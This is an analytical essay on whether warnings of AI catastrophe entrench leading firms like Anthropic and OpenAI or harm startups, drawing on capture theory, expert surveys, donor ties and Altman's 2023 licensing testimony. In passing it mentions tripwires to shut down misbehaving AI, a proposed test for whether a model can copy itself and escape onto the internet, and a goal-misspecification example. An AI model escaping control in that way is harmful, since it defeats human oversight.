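# Who Benefits from Warnings of AI Catastrophe? The Regulatory Capture Claim and the Claim of Harm to Industry

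## The two accusations and what evidence could test them

Since 2023, company heads, researchers and politicians have publicly warned that advanced AI could cause mass death or slip out of human control. These warnings have drawn two accusations. The entrenchment claim is that they lead to rules that protect the leading AI companies from competitors. The hampering claim is that they slow or damage the AI industry, or at least its smaller firms. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, made both accusations in a single post on X on 14 October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Lee (2025) quoted both statements in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make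 It a White House Target*.

Sacks was answering Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had just published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes Clark's description of the technology as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Two weeks earlier, California had enacted SB 53, which requires AI developers to disclose safety information and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to have backed it publicly. Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he told Bloomberg Anthropic would have preferred one federal standard and had supported the state law because Congress was not acting.

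The two halves of the post are consistent if they refer to different firms. On Sacks's account, Anthropic gains because startups lose. If both halves referred to the same firms, they would seem to conflict, since a company that has captured its regulators should be doing well and an industry in a "regulatory frenzy" should be doing badly.

The two accusations can both be true even when the whole industry shrinks. Suppose a leading company holds a fifth of a market worth $100 billion, and a costly rule drives out so many small firms that the market falls to $60 billion while the company's share doubles. Its sales rise from $20 billion to $24 billion. But the same warnings cannot leave the leading companies both richer and poorer, so anyone who claims that warnings hamper the industry needs to name who is harmed. Sacks named startups. A July 2026 op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *How Anthropic’s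 ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, named the United States, arguing that it had lost ground in the global AI race because Anthropic had begged for government intervention to further its own interests.

### What capture means

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in 1971, when he wrote that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026) quotes the line in *Law Proofing the Future*, a law review article against AI-specific statutes, and gives the usual explanation for why capture happens. The benefits of a slanted rule go to a few firms, which organise to get it, while the costs are spread so thinly across the public that people hardly notice them.

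*Regulatory Capture: A Review* (Ernesto Dal Bó, 2006) distinguishes a broad sense of the term from a narrow one. Broadly, capture is any process through which special interests influence what the state does. Narrowly, it is the process through which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The standard example of the narrow kind is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could fly which routes. In 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (Erick Erickson, *Against AI regulatory capture*, The Alpena News, 2026).

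Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist who often writes about big companies that lobby for regulation, thinks "capture" is the wrong word for AI because it implies that somebody else made the rules and the industry took them over later. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, wrote that no capture is needed where big business already "has custody, as the father of the regulations". Evidence that an agency was captured would be found in its enforcement record and the careers of its staff, while evidence that a company wrote the rules would be found in draft bills, lobbying and amendments. When Sacks posted, the United States had no agency that licensed AI models for Anthropic to capture, so his charge makes sense only in Dal Bó's broad sense or in Carney's.

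The idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" helps explain how a firm could profit from a rule that binds it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, coined the phrase in 1983. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers liked it because it closed the legal shops for a day. The two groups didn't have to talk to each other. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, considers AI safety rules especially prone to this pattern, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison is imperfect because Yandle's groups were different people, whereas Anthropic both warns about AI and sells it, so it could be Baptist, bootlegger or both.

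Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the other idea, raising rivals' costs, in 1983. A firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises the market price by more than the firm's average cost. If a rule adds $1 a unit to the leader's costs and $5 to its rivals', and the price rises by $3, the leader makes $2 more on every unit it still sells. For example, in a dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 1965, small American coal operators alleged that the large mines had agreed with the miners' union to impose high wages across the industry. The large mines used more machinery and less labour, so each wage rise cost them less per ton.

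Safety rules could work in the same way wherever the cost of compliance is fixed. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. A rule that cost every developer $10 million a year would take about 0.015 per cent of that, but half the revenue of a startup with sales of $20 million.

AI has features that make regulatory capture more likely than usual. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), Metcalf argued that the field has "enormous potential" for capture, meaning that powerful organisations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives the reasons as technical complexity, high stakes and the concentration of power in a few large firms. Complexity makes officials depend on the companies for expertise, and high stakes make it hard to vote against anything labelled safety. Metcalf concluded that the design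 of the regulatory process deserves as much care as its goals, which is not an argument for having no rules.

### Who makes each accusation

On the right, the entrenchment claim goes back at least to February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance suggested at the Paris AI summit that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Economists had already made the argument about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in 2023 that an agency license large AI models. A commentary on Econlib, a free-market economics site, pointed out that a firm can sustain its profits by constantly innovating or, more cheaply, by getting the government to limit new entrants. By the autumn of 2026 the claim was common in conservative magazines. *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone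 Dies!* (Coulter, 2026) made it most bluntly. Miller's *Anthropic Armageddon* made a more economic argument, that the next breakthroughs will probably come from small developers and that rules built around Amodei's fears would put a "protective moat" around the firms already in front. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) traced the push for regulation to Anthropic's finances, arguing that the company cannot afford for the AI oligopoly to break up unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

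The left's version of the capture claim shares the suspicion of AI companies but rejects the idea that AI should go unregulated. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but also warned against leaving the job to Anthropic and OpenAI. European campaigners had said something similar around the British government's AI Safety Summit of 2023. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* said that, at its most cynical, talk of distant dangers could be seen as an attempt to shore up market power, capture regulation and build hype, the last of which is the marketing claim that danger sells. The group compared the €113 million that technology companies spend each year on lobbying in the EU with the roughly €2 million a year spent by one of the main funds for European civil society groups working on AI. The gap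 shows that the companies can afford to make themselves heard far more, but not that they spent the €113 million on catastrophe warnings, since the figure covers all their lobbying.

Other critics on the left use "capture" for nearly the opposite conduct. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, sorts corporate influence into 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles coded by hand. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest forbids it. On this account, companies capture regulation by weakening it, and the claim that regulation hampers industry is one of their tools. Sacks's post leaves out this possibility. The paper does not estimate how much capture occurs, and a count of news stories could not do so. Third Bit's *Regulatory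 Capture* (2026), a blog essay, also describes capture that weakens regulation, and adds that the companies best placed to advise governments on AI risk also have the clearest interest in toothless rules.

The hampering claim comes mostly from the right and from investors. Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it’s taking off". In an academic version of the claim, Dickinson argues that laws written in fear of a new technology both entrench incumbents (companies already leading a market) and suppress experiment, and that general law on fraud, negligence and contract can handle most of the harm. This argument combines the two accusations, since the same laws would harm both new firms and untried ideas. On the centre-left, Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former speaker of the House, opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill partly because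 she wanted small entrepreneurs and academics, rather than big technology companies, to lead the field.

Sacks gave the claim its most concrete form in August 2026, after he had left the White House post. He said a federal AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. He argued that models would queue for approval and that China would not accept the same constraints. He said this in an argument that followed the investor Gavin Baker's criticism of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker complained, among other things, that Amodei's warnings were souring the public on AI. He also said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and because Baker's account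 is second-hand, it proves little either way. Kahn (2026) reported the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier AI companies, meaning those that train the most capable general models, while helping smaller competitors. Many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending, or applied only to the most advanced models. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, which he attributed to the cost of computing. He also said he wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while dealing with their particular risks. Clark had also argued for exemptions in October 2025, saying that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help "the entire ecosystem".

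If the exemptions are real, they answer the startup version of the charge, because a rule cannot raise the costs of a firm it does not apply to. They do not answer two other versions. A threshold does nothing for a firm that is about to cross it, which is the firm an incumbent would most fear. And a rule that applies only to the largest developers can still favour one of them over another, for instance if it burdens a company that gives its models away more than one that sells access to them. Amodei is right that it "really depends on what the ‘regulation’ consists of", so the charge has to be judged against the text of each proposal.

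Kahn answered Sacks by comparing AI with other industries, such as restaurants. Restaurant chains can probably comply with food safety rules more cheaply than family restaurants can, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison shows that unequal compliance costs need not end competition. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, where a new entrant needs billions of dollars even before regulators get involved.

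### Benefit, intention, belief and truth

Much of this dispute confuses four questions: who benefits from a warning or from the rule that follows it, whether anyone intended that benefit, whether the speaker believes the warning, and whether the warning is true.

Whether a company benefited from a rule and whether it intended to are separate questions. Yandle's bootleggers gained from Sunday closing laws whether or not they had lobbied for them, and a company may gain from a law it opposed. A company can also scheme for a rule and fail to get it, or get it and find that it helps someone else. Showing intention requires internal documents, or a series of choices that make sense only if the company was seeking the benefit.

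Whether people believe their own warnings is another separate question. A person can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer the way of preventing it that suits their employer. This may be the most common case, but neither Sacks's charge of "fear-mongering" nor the companies' professions of concern account for it. Even AlgorithmWatch, after setting out the cynical reading, added that well-meaning technologists would naturally care more about the newest technology than about duller and more immediate harms. Sincere support for a rule, like the Baptists', also does not show that the rule is harmless to competitors.

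None of this bears on whether the warnings are true. A company that makes sprinklers profits from a strict fire code, but fires are still a real danger. The same reasoning has to apply to the accusers. Sacks is a venture capitalist and Baker is an investor, and people who put money into AI companies have a financial interest in light regulation. That interest is a reason to check what they say about startups, but it does not make what they say false. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes another investor taking the opposite side, so being an investor does not determine which side someone takes.

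Whether the warnings are true is a question for computer scientists, and campaign filings can't answer it. Benefit, intention and belief can be tested against public evidence, though its quality varies. Evidence of benefit comes from the text of a rule and what happens to the market. Evidence of intention and belief is less clear, and comes from what people ask for and spend money on when doing so requires a sacrifice.

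### What each account predicts

The table lists the evidence one would expect in the public record if each accusation were right, and if the people giving the warnings were sincere.

| Evidence | If warnings entrench the leaders | If warnings hamper the industry | If the speaker believes the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying positions | Leading companies ask for licensing, or for limits on open-weight models, and resist clauses that bind only themselves | Most AI companies, large and small, oppose the rules that the warnings inspire | The company backs rules that cost it money or time, in private as in public, and goes on doing so when rivals refuse |
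| Spending | Leading companies pay to pass the rules | The industry pays to stop them | The company, or donors with no stake in it, pay for rules that bring no commercial return |
| Thresholds | Low, or absent, so that small firms pay the fixed costs | Low enough to reach startups, or rules that delay everybody | High enough to spare small firms, and certain to catch the company itself |
| Outcomes | Rules pass, small rivals drop out, and the leaders' share grows by more than computing costs explain | Companies delay products, lose investment or move, and growth lags behind places without the rules | The company bears losses it could have avoided, whether or not any law passes |

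A company's public support for regulation is very weak evidence of its motives, because both a sincere belief in the danger and a wish to entrench itself could produce it. Better evidence comes from cases where belief and self-interest would lead the company to act differently. If a frontier developer supports a clause that raises its own costs and spares its competitors, entrenchment is a poor explanation. Belief is a poor explanation when a developer supports the general idea of a safety law but lobbies to remove the one clause that would cost it something.

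The behaviour of the other large companies matters as much. Stigler's theory is about an industry that acquires regulation for itself, so if AI rules protect the leaders as a group, the group should be lobbying for them. If Meta, Google or OpenAI spends heavily to defeat a rule that Anthropic supports, the claim has to be narrowed to say that Anthropic is using the law against its large rivals. That would still be raising rivals' costs, but the victims would no longer be startups. Lobbying reports can only partly test this. In these quarterly filings, American companies disclose to Congress how much they spent and on which subjects and bills, but not which side they took.

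Outcomes are the hardest evidence to interpret. High computing costs would probably concentrate the industry even if nobody had warned of catastrophe, so a growing market share for the leading firms does not by itself prove the entrenchment claim. Similarly, an industry can grow quickly while a rule keeps it smaller than it would otherwise have been, so rapid growth does not disprove the claim of harm. A fair test compares firms just above and just below a rule's threshold, or places with and without the rule. When a bill fails, nobody gains or loses from its rules, so the record is evidence only of what people wanted.

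A company's support for a mild law does little to show which account is right. A company that endorses a modest disclosure law may believe in the danger and be taking what it can get. It may also hope that the modest law will head off a severe one, which is capture as Birhane and colleagues describe it. The company's response to a stricter bill, when one was available, helps distinguish these motives. So does whether it wanted the mild law to come with preemption, a federal override of state laws on the same subject, because a company that only wanted a minimum standard would have no need to override stronger state laws.

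## The 2023 extinction statement: who signed it and who funded its organisers

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The full statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center said that experts found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many of them shared the concern.

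The short statement named no law, regulator or threshold, and therefore could not raise any company's costs. People who wanted a worldwide ban and people who wanted a few more research grants could both sign it. If it protected the leading companies, it did so indirectly, by making the public more willing to accept rules that the companies requested elsewhere, such as the licensing Altman had suggested to a Senate committee two weeks earlier.

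### Who signed

The Center explained in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that it confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. It lists signatories with their job titles, and the first 50 are split almost evenly between companies and universities.

| Employer | Signatories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Google DeepMind | 7 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, James Manyika |
| OpenAI | 5 | Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati |
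| Anthropic | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Microsoft | 2 | Kevin Scott, Eric Horvitz |
| xAI | 2 | Igor Babuschkin, Tony Wu |
| Inflection AI, Stability AI, HTC | 3 | Mustafa Suleyman, Emad Mostaque, Alvin Wang Graylin |
| Universities and research institutes | 22 | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| Government, nonprofits and others | 7 | Ted Lieu, Bill Gates, Audrey Tang |

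The Center chose the order of the names, so these 50 are the people it most wanted readers to notice, and the proportions in the full list may differ. Some signatories fit more than one row. David Silver held posts at both Google DeepMind and University College London, and Hinton had left Google only that month.

None of the 50 worked at Meta, which was then releasing open-weight models. That fits the suspicion that the warnings suited companies selling access to closed models. But Mostaque signed too, and his company, Stability AI, had made its name with an image generator anyone could download. Signing did not oblige a chief executive to stop training larger models, so a signature is poor evidence of either sincerity or scheming.

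### Warnings older than the companies

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the companies did not make the warnings up. He was answering the marketing claim, the entrenchment claim and the theory that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism, all of which he called "clearly false". His reasons were that the leaders of the AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that any such plot would be "incredibly dumb".

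He is largely right about the history. People were arguing about AI catastrophe well before OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2011 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, tried to persuade Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that work on AI safety deserved money. Tallinn wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally. According to GiveWell's notes (2011), Tallinn admitted it was hard to value such tools so far in advance, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. Karnofsky later helped direct large sums to the field.

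*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The respondents expected superintelligence within 30 years of the first machines with human-level ability, and put the chance that this would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three.

Alexander's main evidence is a meeting on 27 October 2013 between Karnofsky, Amodei and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligent machines for years. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. In Amodei's case, the transcript does not support Alexander's claim that the early warnings were "the exact same" as the later ones. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI told to maximise smiling faces, which fills the universe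 with them and ignores human happiness. According to MIRI's (2014) summary, Amodei and another participant, Jacob Steinhardt, thought failures of that kind implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to inspect the workings of an AI that only answered questions.

In the full transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because it contained learned components whose workings nobody understood. He accepted Yudkowsky's point that an error in the part of a system that modifies itself could distort its later goals. So in 2013 Amodei took the danger seriously enough to argue over its details, but he was one of the sceptics in the conversation.

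By 2017 Amodei was much closer to his present position. He was working at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with nothing to sell, and told the careers podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety. He feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and hoped to get them to cooperate. Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as a policy adviser, proposed a coalition of AI developers that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley later told the *New Yorker*, in remarks that Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

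Hedley's account is one side's memory of an office quarrel. If it is accurate, the more commercially minded people at OpenAI saw the warnings as a hindrance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company made them up for profit. The proposal itself is less helpful to Alexander's case, because an agreement among the existing developers, backed by an international body, might well have made it harder for new ones to enter the market, whatever Amodei and Hedley intended.

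### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, for the claim that independent experts are just as worried. The group received answers from 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, and Alexander writes that most of them were academics without company ties. More than half of the respondents put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority.

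The group uses much the same method each time. For the 2023 survey it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15 per cent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and the group paid people to take part. It randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the questions. The versions about extinction differed slightly, for example in whether they set a limit of 100 years. In 2023 the median answer was 10 per cent for one version and 5 per cent for the others. Alexander does not say which version his 2024 figure comes from, and the choice of version could account for a difference of this size.

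The answers also do not give the probability that AI kills everyone, because the question's wording covers permanent disempowerment, which could leave billions of people alive. Among the 1,321 people who answered one version in 2023, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave much higher numbers than the rest. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in Scientific American, argued that framing the question this way itself promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse.

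When 85 per cent of people ignore a survey, those who answer may be more worried than those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large that effect can be. People attending a Harvard talk on AI risk answered an adapted version of the same question, and their median answer before the talk was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, around ten times the researchers' median.

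AI Impacts has a good answer to this objection. It looked separately at respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no cause to promote. Their median estimate was also 5 per cent. Only about a tenth of respondents said the subject particularly interested them. Around 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have dropped out because of the questions about extinction. Some of the remaining biases run in opposite directions. Women replied less often than men and gave less extreme answers, while people who had studied in Asia also replied less often but gave higher estimates of the risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 results and these checks.

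The same finding weakens the survey as evidence about the danger. If people who have hardly thought about a question give the same answer as everybody else, the answer probably doesn't come from careful analysis, and AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates. The survey is still useful evidence of who holds the belief. Researchers in industry and in universities both gave medians of at least 5 per cent in 2023. The 2016 survey produced the same median for extremely bad outcomes. OpenAI was then a year old and neither Anthropic nor ChatGPT existed, so the companies' later publicity cannot have caused that worry.

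The worry is not unanimous. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have become prominent campaigners on AI risk, while LeCun says he is not worried. Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This is a fair point, but it relies on the same reasoning that Alexander rejects when others apply it to Amodei.

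### People who gave something up

People who gave something up by leaving AI companies provide better evidence that such warnings are sincere. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 per cent. After a decade at Google, though, he may have had little to lose financially.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case is clearer. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the demand after it became public, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. He later started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he believes the chance that AI kills everyone is about 80 per cent.

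Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that many executives softened their language for the press but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If they were exaggerating the danger to sell products, one would expect the opposite. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested, so he left with none.

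Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would gain if frightening talk raised the value of AI companies. But he also wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would presumably lower the value of those shares. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to get ahead of its competitors. His complaint was about what the race would lead the company to do later, and an embittered former employee would probably have made a harsher accusation.

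Some colleagues who stayed agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It is difficult to see what Anthropic gained from his reply, which came two months before the company sold shares to the public.

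The news covers researchers who quit in alarm but not those who quit to earn more elsewhere, so these cases are weak evidence of how common alarm is. They do show that some people who knew the technology well believed the warnings enough to risk real money over them.

### Belief and benefit together

Alexander also argues that a plot of this kind would be stupid, because telling the public that your product may kill them invites politicians to stop you from making it. The day after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, arguing that the people building the technology admit it could threaten humanity. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported both his remarks and the sceptics' view that such warnings are meant to make the products seem all-powerful.

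Anthropic's own conduct towards investors also fits Alexander's view. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, with the regulator on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who thinks the risk of extinction is real, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If Anthropic thought that talk of danger helped sell shares, it had reason to emphasise the danger in the prospectus. However, lawyers write prospectuses, and they have their own reasons to keep the language bland.

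Yet the warnings evidently did not ruin the company. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A company might also have a narrower plot than the one Alexander has in mind, wanting the public frightened enough to support rules on its competitors but not enough to demand a ban. The risk of this strategy does not rule it out, since companies take risks.

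The best reply to Alexander accepts nearly all his evidence. Even if Amodei has believed in the danger for a decade, and most of the academics who signed the 2023 statement have never owned a share in an AI company, the leading companies could still benefit from the warnings, as Yandle's bootleggers did from the Baptists' campaign. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) try to reconcile researchers worried about present harms with those worried about future ones. They treat the corporate value of the extinction story as a complication for both sides, and list whether companies really benefit from it as a point of disagreement.

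Coxon's posts describe well how belief and benefit can become hard to separate. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Anyone who holds that view has a sincere reason to raise billions of dollars, build the most powerful models and want tight rules for competitors. They may not notice any conflict between public duty and commercial interest, because they believe both require the same actions.

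This reply is also weak, because nearly everyone who gives advice gains something from being listened to. A possible benefit therefore proves very little unless there is a rule that protects the people who asked for that rule. The extinction statement contained no such rule, and the evidence of its origins suggests that the companies adopted a fear others had raised first. Alexander has refuted the theory that the companies invented it.

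### Who pays for the warnings

Nonprofits did much to spread that fear, and a small group of donors pays for most of them. The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its $7 billion has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in late 2022 and about $4 million in 2023. A fund belonging to FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave the Center another $6.5 million in 2022, a few months before the exchange collapsed.

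Open Philanthropy also helped to start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics object that a donor with strong views on AI is in effect paying for some of the staff who advise on AI laws. Bristow and colleagues record a similar complaint, that people in the safety movement have mishandled conflicts of interest among political advisers. Congress has accepted fellows funded by scientific societies since the 1970s, but those societies seldom agree on one policy question as closely as the AI safety donors do.

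The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped found in 2014, relied on other funding. Its largest gift was cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, which the institute converted into about $665 million in 2021. Two months before the extinction statement, the institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. A group that wanted to protect the market leader would not have chosen that rule, because OpenAI would have had to stop at once while competitors that had not yet matched GPT-4 could have kept catching up.

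### Donors with shares in Anthropic

People who make either accusation point out that some of these donors also invested in Anthropic. Those who believe the entrenchment claim see the nonprofits as a front that raises the value of the donors' shares, while those who believe the hampering claim think a few rich people with one obsession use them to impose costs on everyone else's startups.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, of $124 million, which was announced in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. FTX invested $500 million the following year, and Fortune (2025) reported that FTX's bankruptcy managers sold Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024 to repay customers. So FTX was already one of Anthropic's largest shareholders when its fund gave $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety. A 1.3 per cent rise in the value of its stake would have covered the gift, so the small size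 of such donations compared with the investments does not rule out a commercial motive.

The personal connections are even closer. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, a seat that came with a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei was one of its technical advisers and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She is now Karnofsky's wife and Anthropic's president, and he has since joined Anthropic too. Because some of the same people are involved in both, the funders' warnings and Anthropic's are not fully independent evidence of the danger.

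The order of events, however, is hard to reconcile with a simple profit motive. Tallinn was trying to raise money for AI safety ten years before he bought into Anthropic. Moskovitz's fortune came mostly from Facebook, now Meta, which has often fought the rules that his grantees support, so he had reason to expect the warnings to cost him money as well. In early 2025 he reportedly moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit, which would mean he no longer stood to profit from them personally. The simplest explanation is that these donors feared AI first and later backed the company that seemed to share their fear. They were still shareholders when the Center published its statement, and readers in 2023 were entitled to know that.

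The overlap is about to become much larger. The Semafor article cites an estimate that sales of Anthropic and OpenAI shares will create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Many Anthropic employees have promised to give away much of what they earn from their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes organisations that could receive the money as well aware that in 2022 the managers of the FTX bankruptcy demanded back grants that nonprofits had already accepted.

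Relying on donors who hold Anthropic shares would probably not make safety groups more alarmist, because a pause in frontier development, or a law that seriously reduced Anthropic's revenue, would cut the value of those donors' gifts. The groups would have a financial reason to support mild rules, to spare Anthropic when they criticise AI companies, and to stay quiet about the kind of ban that Coxon, who had no Anthropic shares, felt free to mention.

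## OpenAI's licensing proposal and the European AI Act, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to consider licensing the most powerful AI models. Economists expect established firms to favor such rules, and critics of the AI companies have cited his testimony ever since. In June 2023, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials for lighter obligations under the AI Act.

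### Altman's licence

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", but did not mention a new agency. At the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power and asked whether an agency should issue licences, and Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that". Senator John Kennedy then asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, audits by independent experts, and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. These answers come from the rush version that Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*.

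Altman thought a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, although the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and not for the models of 2023, so by his account it would have cost OpenAI nothing at first.

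Altman said repeatedly that the rules should spare startups, open-source projects and independent researchers. He said the pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", and warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. If Congress had followed his advice, ordinary startups would not have needed a licence, but the government, and anyone with influence over it, would still have had a veto over new firms that reached the frontier.

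Licensing would also have burdened existing firms unequally. Withdrawing a licence works only if the developer still controls the model. OpenAI could have switched off GPT-4, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Meta, which released open-weight models, would therefore have had more to fear than OpenAI even if both had crossed the threshold at the same time. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that having few companies at the frontier brought "benefits and danger", the benefit being that regulators would have fewer firms to watch.

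Congress never passed a licensing law, though Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the hearing, included licensing in an outline for a bill that September. When Altman testified again in May 2025, Fortune (2025) described his message as "worlds away" from that of 2023. The Washington Post reported that he now thought requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

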